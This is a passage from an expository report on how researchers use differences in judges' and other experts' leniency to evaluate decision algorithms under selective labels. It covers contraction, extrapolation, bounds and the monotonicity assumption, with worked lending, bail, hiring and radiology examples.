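In *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, Mathioudakis describes a version of contraction that takes each judge's releases and reduces them to the approval rate of the next stricter judge. A major drawback, in his view, is that the data must include judges at the approval rate of interest. His alternative predicts outcomes from recorded characteristics, so it works at any approval rate. But it assumes that all judges assess risk from the same recorded facts, so it loses contraction's main advantage when experts have private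 information.

The result also depends on how many cases the most lenient expert handled. In the lending example, the algorithm has 18 fewer failures per 1,000 applications than the middle officer. With 1,000 applications in each batch, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 more failures to 45 fewer, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Each officer would need roughly 2,200 applications for a difference of this size to be statistically significant.

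Adding officers instead of giving each officer more applications can make the problem worse. If 50 equally lenient officers each decide 40 applications and approve 80% on average, the highest approval rate among them will usually be above 90% by chance, perhaps because that officer received unusually safe applicants. Contraction would then start from those safer applicants, which would make the algorithm look better than it is.

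A researcher can reduce this risk by identifying lenient experts from one set of cases and counting failures in another. Pooling experts also helps, because a whole quintile of judges is much less likely than a single judge to have had a lucky caseload.

### What the most lenient expert contributes

Even with plenty of data, the 94 failures in the example come from a combined process in which the lenient officer screens first and the algorithm then declines more people. An algorithm working alone would also have to decide on the 100 applicants the officer refused, and it might approve some of them.

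Suppose the algorithm would approve 20 of those 100. To stay at 800 approvals, it would have to decline 20 more of the officer's borrowers. If 8 of these had defaulted, the known defaults would fall from 94 to 86. Even if all 20 newly approved borrowers defaulted, the total would be 106, still below the middle officer's 112, so in this case the comparison would favor the algorithm even without data from the lenient officer.

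Now suppose the algorithm would approve 40 of the 100, and 14 of the 40 borrowers it dropped to make room had defaulted. The known failures fall to 80, but the 40 newly approved borrowers could add as many as 40 more, for 120 in total. The lender could no longer be sure that the algorithm alone would beat the middle officer. Contraction is therefore most informative about an algorithm working alone when the algorithm would decline nearly all the cases that the lenient expert declined. A researcher can check this using only the files and the decisions.

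The comparison also depends on the lenient expert's skill. Suppose the lenient officer is unusually good at spotting fraud over the phone and refuses exactly the applicants who would have fooled both the algorithm and the other officers. Some of the algorithm's measured performance under contraction would then be due to that officer's skill. In New York, the algorithm might have looked good because the most lenient judges were especially good at screening out the worst defendants before the algorithm was applied to the rest.

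Kleinberg and colleagues raised this possibility and report evidence that it does not explain their results. One test for such an ability compares the failure rates of lenient and strict experts on approved cases with the same predicted risk. Lenient experts approve more of these cases, so if all experts used private information equally well, the lenient ones should have a failure rate at least as high as the strict ones. A clearly lower rate would suggest that lenient experts use private information better. The test can't rule out every difference in skill, since lenient experts might be better at spotting one type of bad risk and worse at another.

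Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and prefer to treat the assigned expert as an instrumental variable. In their analysis, data from several experts determine an algorithm's error rate over all cases only under assumptions that they describe as overly strong. Without those assumptions, the data give only a range for the error rate. Their criticism applies mainly to claims about all cases, because the narrower comparison of a stricter expert with a lenient expert plus the algorithm uses only recorded outcomes.

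The "expert" need not be a single person. Chen and colleagues describe work by Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi, who extended the approach to immigration detention in 2022, using the quasi-random assignment of detainees to prisons with different release rates.

### Marginal applicants for a job

Contraction tests an algorithm by which cases it would decline. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) instead uses differences in leniency to test whether an algorithm can pick out the best of the cases on which experts disagree. The paper examines first-round interviews at a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Approving an applicant means granting an interview, and the outcome is whether the applicant then receives and accepts a job offer.

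The researchers built two algorithms. A conventional one ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The other also gave weight to exploration. If two applicants had the same predicted chance, it gave the higher rank to the one whose prediction was less certain, because interviewing that person would provide more information. They called this the UCB model because it ranks applicants by the "upper confidence bound" on each prediction.

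The first comparison covered only applicants who had an interview. Those whom either algorithm scored highly were much more likely to be hired, while those whom human screeners were more likely to select were no more likely to be hired than the rest, and possibly slightly less. This comparison may be unfair to the screeners, because an applicant with an unpromising CV may have got an interview thanks to some other strength that a screener noticed. Such cases would hide the screeners' skill.

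For a second estimate, the researchers used interviewed applicants to stand in for similar ones who had no interview. The estimated hiring rate was 32% for the conventional algorithm's choices, 27% for the UCB model's and 10% for the human screeners'. The difference is large, but the estimate relies on recorded facts rather than on screeners' leniency. It assumes that applicants with similar records are comparable whether or not screeners chose to interview them. Li and colleagues consider this realistic here because screeners worked from largely the same CV information as the algorithms and never met the applicants. Private information is therefore a smaller worry than in a courtroom.

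They then used differences in leniency to test that assumption. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners granted interviews more readily than others. If screeners could recognise promising applicants, the strict ones should have chosen better interviewees, just as the strict loan officer's borrowers defaulted less often than the lenient officer's. But the applicants strict screeners chose had no better outcomes than those lenient screeners chose.

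The marginal applicants therefore did at least as well as those strict screeners picked, so the strict screeners did not improve the average quality of their picks by turning the marginal applicants away.

An algorithm adds something useful if it can sort these marginal applicants. To test this, a researcher can calculate the marginal outcome separately for cases with high and low scores. In the lending example, the lenient officer made 100 more loans than the middle officer, with 32 more defaults. Suppose the AI rated 60 of those loans as low risk, with 12 defaults, and 40 as high risk, with 20 defaults. The marginal failure rate would be 20% in the low-risk group and 50% in the high-risk group, so the lender could make the first 60 loans and refuse the other 40. Unlike contraction, this calculation needs monotonicity, because it attributes the differences between officers entirely to compliers.

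Li and colleagues found that marginal applicants with high UCB scores had better hiring outcomes than those with low scores and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Following the conventional algorithm at the margin would have improved hiring rates by a similar amount but given these groups fewer interviews. The gap between the algorithms was larger when they chose all the interviewees. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of the conventional algorithm's choices and 24.3% of the UCB model's, compared with 9.4% of the people the company actually interviewed.

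Being hired is an imperfect measure of quality because interviewers at the same company decide who gets an offer. An algorithm could do well by predicting their preferences, including their prejudices. The researchers also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small group of hired workers. Their algorithms' scores were more closely related to these workers' later success than were the scores of a model trained to imitate the human screeners. However, everyone in this group had already passed both the screening and the interviews.

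The leniency results also cover only applicants whom at least some screeners would interview. A system designed to explore favors people unlike those the company has interviewed before, and even the most lenient screener might reject some of them.

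## How can outcomes be estimated for cases that experts declined?

Contraction can't estimate outcomes for the 100 applicants whom the most lenient loan officer refused, because none of them had a loan. If an officer approved everyone, that officer's borrowers would be a fair sample of all applicants, so their default rate would equal the average risk of every case, P(Y\*=1). Courts and lenders rarely have such an expert. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimate the results of a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge. They plot each real judge's conditional failure rate against leniency, fit a line or curve, and read off its value at an approval rate of 100%.

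### Extending the line

The three loan officers approve 60%, 80% and 90% of applications, and their conditional failure rates are 10%, 14% and 16%. The rate rises by two points for every ten points of leniency, so a straight line reaches 18% at full approval. A lender who approved all 1,000 applicants could then expect 180 defaults. The lenient officer's borrowers account for 144 of them, which leaves 36 among the 100 people this officer refused. In general:

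P(Y\*=1 | D=0) = (average risk − failure rate) / (1 − approval rate)

For the lenient officer, this is (18% − 14.4%) / 10%, or 36%, which plausibly continues the rise in marginal failure rates from 26% to 32%. The same line gives an impossible failure rate of −2% at an approval rate of zero, but it only needs to be accurate between the most lenient officers' approval rate and 100%.

### Bounds that need no line

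A lender who distrusts the line can use the lenient officer's records alone. If all 100 refused applicants would have repaid, the average risk is 14.4%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 24.4%. The same reasoning works for any expert:

failure rate ≤ P(Y\*=1) ≤ failure rate + (1 − approval rate)

The width of this range is the share of cases that the expert declined, so more lenient experts give narrower ranges. Based on the middle officer's records, the average is between 11.2% and 31.2%. Based on the strict officer's, it is between 6% and 46%. Because the officers see comparable applicants, the true average must lie in all three ranges. Here the lenient officer's range falls inside the other two, but a less lenient expert's records can sometimes narrow the range further. For example, an officer who approved 850 applications and had 150 defaults would raise the lower limit to 15%.

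Assumptions about the shape of the curve narrow the range further. If the refused applicants are at least as risky as the lenient officer's borrowers, who default at 16%, the average risk is at least 16%. If risk keeps rising as officers approve more people, the refused applicants should default at 32% or more, which raises the minimum average to 17.6%. The second assumption is stronger because the 32% figure depends on monotonicity.

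An upper limit requires a smoothness assumption, which is that risk doesn't jump too sharply from one group to the next. If the refused applicants are at most ten points riskier than the lenient officer's last 100 borrowers, at most 42% of them would default, and the average risk is at most 18.6%. The range has shrunk from ten points to one, almost entirely because of the assumptions.

### Experts of unequal skill

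Extrapolation itself doesn't need monotonicity. It uses only each officer's own averages, and any officer who approved everyone would have the same borrowers, however good their judgment.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, in which each expert's conditional failure rate is:

average risk − (λ / 2) × (1 − approval rate)

Here λ measures the expert's skill. An officer with λ=0 chooses at random and has the average failure rate at any level of leniency. A skilled officer has a below-average failure rate, but the gap shrinks as the officer approves more people and disappears at 100%. The three loan officers all fit this formula with an average risk of 18% and λ=0.4. If the lender replaced the middle officer with two others who also approved 80% but had λ=0.3 and λ=0.5, their borrowers would default at 15% and 13%. Those two officers must rank applicants differently, but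 their average default rate is still 14%, so the line doesn't move.

The estimate depends on how skill varies with leniency. The average relationship in this model is a straight line if the two are unrelated, but a quadratic curve if skill rises or falls steadily with leniency. In the second case, fitting a straight line will give the wrong estimate. If the lenient officer were only half as skilled as the others, that officer's borrowers would default at 17%, and the best-fitting line through the three officers would reach 19% instead of the true 18%. The method still requires random assignment and exclusion.

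### Dependence on the most lenient experts

A linear extrapolation fits one line to all the experts. A local-linear extrapolation gives more weight to experts whose approval rates are closest to 100%, so a bend in the curve among strict experts distorts the estimate less, but the estimate depends on fewer experts.

In the lending example, fitting a line to only the two most lenient officers makes the estimate less precise. The best-fitting line through all three officers gives the most lenient officer's rate plus half the difference between the other two, 16 + (14 − 10)/2. The line through the two most lenient gives 16 + (16 − 14). Both estimates are 18%, but a one-point error in the most lenient officer's rate moves the first by one point and the second by two. With 1,000 applications per officer, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for the first estimate and more than 5 for the second,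 so the second is about as imprecise as the bounds from the most lenient officer alone.

Arnold and colleagues had far more data, with 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 and 268 judges. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. Besides fitting lines and curves, they estimated a model in which judges differ in skill and willingness to release. The first two columns of figures below are their estimates of average risk, with standard errors in brackets. The last column applies the formula for declined cases to the study's overall release rate of 73% and its misconduct rate of 29.9% among released defendants.

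| Method | White defendants | Black defendants | Implied misconduct rate of jailed defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% (2.1) | 39.4% (2.1) | 52% |
| Straight line | 33.8% (0.7) | 40.0% (0.6) | 56% |
| Local linear | 34.6% (1.4) | 43.6% (1.6) | 65% |
| Model of judges | 39.1% (0.7) | 44.1% (0.7) | 74% |

Every method implies that the jailed defendants were much riskier than the released ones, so the judges were sorting defendants with some success. But estimates of how much riskier differ between methods. Because only 27% of defendants were jailed, each percentage point of difference in the estimated average for all defendants becomes almost four points in the estimate for the jailed ones. The standard errors don't reflect these differences between methods, because they measure only sampling error for the chosen curve, not the risk that the curve is wrong.

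The researchers checked their curves on the misconduct rate predicted from recorded facts, which they knew for all defendants. Extrapolating this rate from released defendants gave an estimate close to the true average for all defendants. The local-linear method's 95% confidence interval included the true figure for black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is good evidence that the method handles recorded risk well, but private information could make the curve for actual misconduct bend differently.

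Some of the release rates closest to 100% are also partly the result of a statistical adjustment. Defendants were comparable only within the same court and period, so the researchers used a regression to adjust each judge's rates. A judge with an adjusted release rate above 90% may have released a smaller share of defendants, but in a court with riskier defendants. The adjustment assumes that a given court or period shifts every judge's rates by the same amount. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, the results were similar but much less precise.

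### Scoring an algorithm at each cut-off

The average risk of all cases is the failure rate of a policy that approves everyone. To score an algorithm that is more selective, a researcher can repeat the exercise on the cases it would approve. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, do this in a study of judges who could override a risk score. If an algorithm approves every case with a score of s or lower, its conditional failure rate is simply the average risk of those cases:

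P(Y\*=1 | A=1) = P(Y\*=1 | score ≤ s)

The researcher drops all cases with scores above a cut-off, recalculates each expert's approval rate and conditional failure rate for the rest, and extends the line to a 100% approval rate. Repeating this at different cut-offs gives the algorithm's failure rate at every approval rate.

Suppose the lender takes the 600 applications in each batch that the AI rates as safest. The strict officer approves 85% of them, the middle officer 95% and the lenient officer 98%, and the approved borrowers default at rates of about 6.5%, 7.5% and 7.8%. The line through these points reaches 8% at full approval, or 48 defaults among the AI's 600 choices. The strict officer also approved 600 applications in total and had 60 defaults. The lender hardly needs the line here, because the lenient officer refused only 12 of the AI's 600 choices and had 46 defaults among the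 rest, so the AI's total must lie between 46 and 58.

Outcomes for declined cases are generally easier to estimate at low cut-offs because experts approve most of the cases that look safe. Angelova and colleagues report that at the lower risk scores, at least one judge had usually released everybody. Their estimates varied little with the method. The average misconduct rate for all defendants was 14.7% with linear extrapolation and 13.5% with local-linear extrapolation. For defendants the score recommended releasing, the rates were 13.8% and 12.8%. They also checked their results by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and using bounds for the remaining defendants.

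### Discrimination by judges and algorithms

Arnold and colleagues developed their method to measure discrimination, which they define as a difference in release rates between white and black defendants with the same misconduct potential, Y\*. For defendants who would stay out of trouble, the release rate is:

P(D=1 | Y\*=0) = P(D=1, Y\*=0) / (1 − P(Y\*=1))

The researchers calculate this separately for each race. The numerator comes from court records, and the average risk in the denominator comes from extrapolation. With the local-linear estimates, the study's unadjusted figures imply that judges released about 86% of white defendants and 82% of black defendants who would not have committed misconduct if released. They also released about 59% of white defendants and 53% of black defendants who would have.

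After adjustment for court and time, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black defendants. The researchers estimate that 4.2 points of this gap would remain between defendants with the same misconduct potential. The straight line and the quadratic curve both give 5.4 points, so this estimate depends much less on the choice of curve than the estimated misconduct rate of jailed defendants does. Bounds also support it, putting the gap between 2 and 9 points when calculated at a release rate of 80%, and between 4 and 7 points at 90%.

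The outcome may be biased because it includes arrests. If police are more likely to arrest a black defendant than a white one for the same behaviour, the method overstates black defendants' risk and understates discrimination by judges. The researchers found a similar gap when they counted only missed court dates.

The same team had already applied the approach to algorithms. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained gradient-boosted decision trees on released defendants and set the cut-off so that the algorithm would release 73% of all defendants, as the judges had. To measure the algorithm's discrimination, they needed P(A=1, Y\*=1), the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. The lender could not calculate this failure rate for its AI. The team computed the share of each judge's released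 defendants who met both conditions, then extrapolated to what the share would be if every defendant were released.

The algorithm did not use race, but it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A simpler regression-based algorithm had a gap of 6.7 points. Measuring the first algorithm's discrimination only on released defendants would have understated it by 1.2 points, so selective labels caused little bias here.

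The published figures also allow a rough comparison with the judges. The algorithm's estimated failure rate was 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for black defendants, or about 21.9% overall, and the judges' rate was 21.8%. On these figures, the algorithm did no better than the judges at the same release rate, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues had estimated large gains in the same city. Their algorithm predicted only missed court dates, and their simulation assumed that jailed defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. The local-linear estimates imply that jailed defendants were far riskier, so releasing any of them would raise the failure rate more. The comparison is too crude to overturn the earlier result, because the judges' figure isn't adjusted for court and time and a different curve could favour the algorithm. But it shows how much an algorithm's apparent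 advantage can depend on what researchers assume about people in jail.

### Training an algorithm on selected data

Extrapolation can also help to build an algorithm. A linear regression can be fitted from certain averages, such as the share of all defendants who have a prior felony conviction and would commit misconduct, without knowing each defendant's outcome. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, extrapolate these averages one at a time across New York's judges. They can then fit a regression for all defendants, including those whose outcomes nobody saw.

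They also remove discrimination from the algorithm's inputs. Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, so an algorithm that counts convictions gives them higher risk scores. The researchers estimate this gap for each input and subtract it from black defendants' values. A conventional algorithm had given black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the adjustment eliminated the difference. The adjustment uses race explicitly, so its legal status in the United States is unclear.

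The new algorithm's mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted risk and actual outcome, was 12.1% lower than the conventional algorithm's. Correcting for selection alone reduced the error by 12.5%, so also removing discrimination made the predictions only slightly less accurate. But the researchers measured the errors with the same extrapolated averages that they used to fit the regression. A regression fitted to minimise that measure will always have a lower error on it than a conventional one with the same inputs, so the size of the gain is reliable only if the extrapolation is.

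Chen and colleagues train algorithms without extending a line to full approval. With Z for the assigned expert, they show when the following ratio gives the risk of all cases with the same recorded facts, X:

P(Y\*=1 | X) = Cov(Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

This is the formula for a marginal failure rate, applied separately to each set of recorded facts. It gives the average risk only if cases whose approval depends heavily on the assigned expert are, on average, as risky as other cases with the same record. This condition is demanding. If the loan officers' applicants all had identical files and Z were each officer's leniency, the ratio would be 27.7%. But given the lenient officer's records, the average risk can be at most 24.4%, so the condition would not hold.

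When the condition fails, Chen and colleagues train the algorithm to minimize its error in the worst case that the data allow. This protects against private information, but the algorithm may be too cautious if the actual situation is less severe.

### Bounding the difference directly

A lender who only wants to know whether the AI beats a loan officer can bound the difference in their performance directly, without estimating the performance of each. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that some of the uncertainty cancels out in this comparison.

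Accuracy here is the share of correct decisions, counting a refusal as correct if the applicant would have defaulted. The AI and the middle officer both approve 750 of 1,000 applications and both refuse 150. Each also approves 50 that the other refuses. Nobody knows which of the officer's 200 refusals were correct, so the officer's accuracy lies between 68.8% and 88.8%. The AI's lies between 67.8% and 87.8%. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the AI could be anywhere from 21 points worse to 19 points better.

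But the AI and the officer are either both right or both wrong about the 150 applicants whom both refuse, so these cases can't affect the difference between them. Of the 50 people whom only the officer approved, 20 defaulted, so the AI was right about 20 and the officer about 30. The only remaining uncertainty is about the 50 people whom only the AI would approve. The AI is therefore between 6 points worse and 4 points better than the officer. The range has shrunk from 40 points to 10, and this 30-point reduction is twice the share of applicants whom both refuse. The range for the conditional failure rate doesn't shrink in this way, because that rate already ignores refused applicants.

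Differences in leniency can narrow the range again, and Guerdan and colleagues designed their method to accept bounds derived from them. In an earlier example, the lenient officer's records implied that the AI's approvals would lead to at most 106 defaults, compared with 112 for the middle officer. Because the AI and the middle officer each approve 800 applications, each default the AI avoids also means one more correct refusal. Ignoring sampling error, the AI would therefore be at least 1.2 percentage points more accurate.

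The method works best when the new decision-maker uses only recorded facts, as an AI working alone would. The existing decision-maker can be an expert working unaided or one who already sees an AI's recommendations. Guerdan and colleagues note that the range tends to be too wide to be useful if the new decision-maker would also have private information. So a lender that plans to start showing its officers an AI's recommendations can't learn much this way about how well the officers would decide with the AI's help, and would do better to run a trial.

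## Do the experts have to rank cases in the same order?

The loan officers' marginal failure rates of 26% and 32% are correct only under monotonicity, the assumption that a more lenient officer approves everyone whom a stricter officer would approve. Write Dᵢ(j) for the decision that expert j would make on case i. Monotonicity then means that for any two experts j and k, one of these statements is true:

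- Dᵢ(j) ≥ Dᵢ(k) for every case i
- Dᵢ(j) ≤ Dᵢ(k) for every case i

A single applicant whom the strict officer would approve and the lenient one would refuse is enough to break it.

The econometrician Edward Vytlacil proved in 2002 that monotonicity holds exactly when experts behave as if they shared one ranking of cases and differed only in their cut-offs:

Dᵢ(j) = 1 if Rᵢ ≤ cⱼ, and 0 otherwise

Here Rᵢ is the position of case i in the shared ranking, and cⱼ is expert j's cut-off. Monotonicity implies that such a ranking exists. If nobody is a defier, 600 of every 1,000 applicants would get a loan from all three officers, 200 from the middle and lenient officers, 100 from the lenient officer alone, and 100 from nobody. Listing the groups in that order gives a ranking that fits every decision. The order within each group doesn't matter, so the officers can disagree about which of the 600 is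 safest. The shared ranking can also be a bad one, since three officers who all approved applicants in alphabetical order would still satisfy monotonicity.

### Different criteria and different skill

Experts can disagree about how cautious to be without breaking monotonicity. Chyn and colleagues model a judge who jails a defendant when the estimated probability of misconduct reaches the threshold

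b / (a + b + c)

where a is the cost the judge attaches to releasing someone who then misbehaves, b the cost of jailing someone harmless, and c the benefit of jailing someone who would have misbehaved. With c at zero, a judge who considers the two errors equally bad jails people from a risk of 50% upwards, and a judge who considers a wrongful release three times as bad starts at 25%. If both estimate the same risk for every defendant, the first releases everyone the second does, plus some others.

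Experts won't all rank cases in the same order if they apply different criteria. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that patent examiners must consider whether an invention is useful, new and non-obvious, and that they probably weigh these qualities differently. *Are strict judges always strict?*, an article from the Norwegian business school BI, gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offences but lenient towards white-collar crime.

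It also fails if experts have the same aims but differ in skill, because the less skilled ones make mistakes that change how they rank cases. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied this among radiologists who examined chest X-rays for pneumonia at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was working at the time. The researchers counted a case as missed if a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

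Clearing a patient corresponds to approval here, because missed cases can show up only among patients the radiologist cleared. Under monotonicity, a radiologist who diagnoses more patients would catch every case that a colleague who diagnoses fewer would catch, and so couldn't miss more. But the radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

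Chan and his co-authors attribute the pattern to differences in skill. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than diagnosing one unnecessarily, so radiologists who are less skilled at reading X-rays do well to diagnose it more readily, but they still miss more cases. They estimate that differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. Unlike these percentages, the evidence against a shared ranking doesn't depend on the researchers' model of how radiologists decide, but it does require that the radiologists had comparable patients.

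### A negative estimate from positive effects

Defiers count negatively in a comparison of two experts, and this can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose one patent examiner approves 60% of applications and another approves 50%. Compliers, whom only the first examiner would approve, make up 15% of applications, and a patent raises their chance of inventing something else by 0.2. Defiers, whom only the second would approve, make up 5%, and a patent raises their chance by 0.8. The estimate is:

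(0.15 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8) / (0.60 − 0.50) = (0.03 − 0.04) / 0.10 = −0.1

Patents help every applicant in this example, but the researcher would conclude that they discourage invention.

With loan records, the same figures would mean that compliers default at 20% and defiers at 80%, and the estimated marginal failure rate would be −10%. A default rate can't be negative, so the researcher would notice the problem. If the defiers instead defaulted at 40%, the estimate would be (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.10, or 10%. That looks plausible, but it is half the compliers' true rate and a quarter of the defiers'.

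The impossible estimate is still useful, because it shows that the more lenient loan officer is the better judge of borrowers by either of the first two yardsticks in this report. For every 1,000 applications, that officer made 100 more loans than the other and had ten fewer defaults. A lender would hope for the same pattern from an AI added to the rota, but a researcher who assumes monotonicity rules it out from the start.

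### Average monotonicity

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, proposed a weaker condition called average monotonicity. For each case, the experts who would approve it must be more lenient, on average, than the experts who would decline it. Individual pairs of experts can then disagree in the "wrong" direction, as long as the overall pattern for each case is right. If experts have equal caseloads, the condition for case i is:

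Σ (pⱼ − p̄) Dᵢ(j) ≥ 0

where pⱼ is expert j's approval rate, p̄ is the average approval rate, and the sum runs over all experts.

The three loan officers approve 60%, 80% and 90% of applications. An applicant whom only the middle officer would approve is a complier when we compare the strict and middle officers, and a defier when we compare the middle and lenient ones. The first comparison gets more weight because those two officers' approval rates are 20 points apart, while the other pair's are 10 points apart. The applicant therefore gets a positive weight in the overall estimate, and average monotonicity holds. Average monotonicity fails for an applicant whom the strict and lenient officers would approve but the middle one would refuse, because the two who would approve have an average approval rate of 75%, below the middle officer's 80%.

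Under average monotonicity, no case gets a negative weight, so the usual estimate is still a genuine average. The 27.7% marginal failure rate for the three officers would still be such an average. The separate figures of 26% and 32% would not, because each comes from a single pair of officers, and with only two experts average monotonicity is the same as ordinary monotonicity. Chyn and colleagues note that researchers who assume only average monotonicity also can't estimate the marginal treatment effects, the curve that shows how risk changes as experts approve more cases.

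Average monotonicity can fail too. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, proves that judges who weigh evidence rationally will violate it if the signals they act on are symmetric and they have no strong presumption either way. For example, suppose 820 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay and 180 would default. One officer recognises both kinds correctly 90% of the time and another 70%, and each follows their own impression.

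| Officer | Good applicants approved | Bad applicants approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 738 | 18 | 75.6% |
| 70% accurate | 574 | 54 | 62.8% |

Neither officer is careless or biased, and both have the same goal. The more accurate officer appears more lenient because most applicants are good. But the officer who appears stricter is more likely to approve bad applicants, so many of those applicants are defiers. The estimated marginal failure rate is (18 − 54) / (756 − 628), or −28%.

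Defiers don't bias the estimate if they respond to the decision in the same way as compliers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also describe a more general defence, which Clément de Chaisemartin published in 2017. If some of the compliers match the defiers in number and average effect, the two groups cancel out, and the estimate is correct for the remaining compliers. In the lending example where defiers default at 40%, there are 150 compliers with 30 defaults and 50 defiers with 20 defaults. If 50 of the compliers also had 20 defaults, the other 100 had ten, and the estimate of 10% is correct for them. When the defiers default at 80%, no group of 50 compliers can match them, because the 50 defiers have 40 defaults and all the compliers together have only 30.

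### Judges who vote on the same case

In most leniency designs, only one expert decides each case, so nobody can see whether a colleague would have disagreed. Appeal courts are an exception because several judges vote on the same case. Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* (*American Economic Review*, 2026) uses such panels to count violations directly. A case violates monotonicity if one judge sided with the prosecution and a second did not, even though the second sides with the prosecution more often overall.

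The study covers more than 2,900 cases in five settings, including the Norwegian Court of Appeals. The table gives the results for three of the courts. The violation rates are shares of the cases on which judges disagreed.

| Court | Judges per case | Cases | Monotonicity violated | Average monotonicity violated | Total negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo Appeal Court | 5 | 1,306 | 35% | 11% | 0.09 |
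| Brazilian Superior Court | 5 | 76 | 49% | 9% | 0.06 |
| US Supreme Court | 9 | 1,516 | 42% | 4% | 0.01 |

Ordinary monotonicity often fails, but usually for only a few pairs of judges. In the São Paulo cases that violated it, an average of two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. In the US Supreme Court cases that violated it, the average was 3.3 of 36. The other pairs usually outweigh these, so average monotonicity fails much less often.

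The last column makes it possible to estimate the bias. All the weights add up to one, so in São Paulo the positive weights total 1.09 and the negative ones 0.09. As an example of severe differences between cases, Sigstad supposes that the decision has an effect of 0.3 in cases that satisfy average monotonicity and 0.6 in cases that violate it. The estimate would then be:

1.09 × 0.3 − 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.273

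This is about 0.03 too low. The same calculation gives an error of about 0.02 for the Brazilian Superior Court and 0.003 for the US Supreme Court.

Comparing the strictest judge with the most lenient was also fairly safe. These two were in the wrong order in 4.3% of the São Paulo cases, 2.6% of the Brazilian Superior Court cases and 1.1% of the US Supreme Court cases. Comparing the most lenient judge with every other judge was riskier, because at least one pair was in the wrong order in 26%, 11% and 7% of cases, respectively.

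Judges on a panel influence each other, which makes it harder to apply these results to people who decide alone. In São Paulo, having a colleague who was 10 points stricter raised a judge's probability of voting for the prosecution by 3.5 points. The judges' first votes imply that pairs would disagree in at least 7% of cases, but pairs who sat together disagreed in only 0.6%. Sometimes only the stricter judge votes for the prosecution, and sometimes only the more lenient one does. Sigstad's violation rates carry over to individual decisions if panels reduce both kinds of disagreement in the same proportion. If judges are especially reluctant to dissent when it would be out of character, judges who sit alone violate monotonicity more often than these figures suggest.

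The radiologists are another reason for caution, because differences in skill may matter more for people who make quick decisions from an image or a short interview than for appeal judges, who read the same file and have time to study it. The bias also grows with the difference between ordinary cases and those with negative weights. That difference could be large when a study measures the risk of failure, because a strict expert who is the only one to approve a case may have missed a danger that the others noticed. If ordinary marginal cases failed at 30% and the negatively weighted ones at 90%, the São Paulo weights would give an estimate of about 25%.

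### Which cases the estimate describes

Even if average monotonicity holds, it doesn't determine whose outcomes the estimate describes. Suppose the middle loan officer approved 74% of applications instead of 80%, which is 14 points above the strict officer and 16 below the lenient one. An applicant whom only the middle officer would approve would now have a negative weight, and one whom everybody except the middle officer would approve would have a positive weight. The signs switch at 75%, where the middle officer's approval rate equals the average of all three.

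*Target-Population Fragility in Judge IV under Average Monotonicity* (Coulibaly and Sawadogo, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen with any number of experts whenever one of them has an approval rate close to the average. Under ordinary monotonicity, sampling error only makes the estimate less precise, but under average monotonicity it can also leave the researcher unsure which kinds of case the estimate averages over.

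They checked this with 331,971 bail cases decided by eight magistrates in Philadelphia, in a study of whether detention before trial makes a conviction more likely. Three magistrates, who handled about 29% of the cases, had detention rates too close to the average to place them reliably above or below it. The closest was 0.09 percentage points away. Varying these magistrates' rates within the range of sampling error changed the estimated effect of detention by up to 38%, though it remained positive. A researcher could be fairly confident of the effect's direction but not its size.

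### Tests and what they miss

If two experts rank cases in the same order and approve the same proportion, they must approve the same cases, so their failure rates must be equal. In an earlier example, two officers each approved 800 of 1,000 applications, and one had 104 defaults while the other had 120. If that difference in default rates persisted with unlimited data, the officers could not share a ranking. But with 1,000 applications each, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

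Frandsen and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test with two parts. The first checks whether experts' average outcomes lie on a smooth curve when plotted against their leniency. The second checks whether any part of the curve is so steep that it implies an impossible effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average can't change by more than one percentage point for each percentage-point change in leniency.

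Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, show that this leaves some information in the data unused. If more lenient experts approve every case that stricter ones would, then as leniency rises, the share of an expert's cases that are approved and have a given outcome can never fall, and the share that are declined and have that outcome can never rise.

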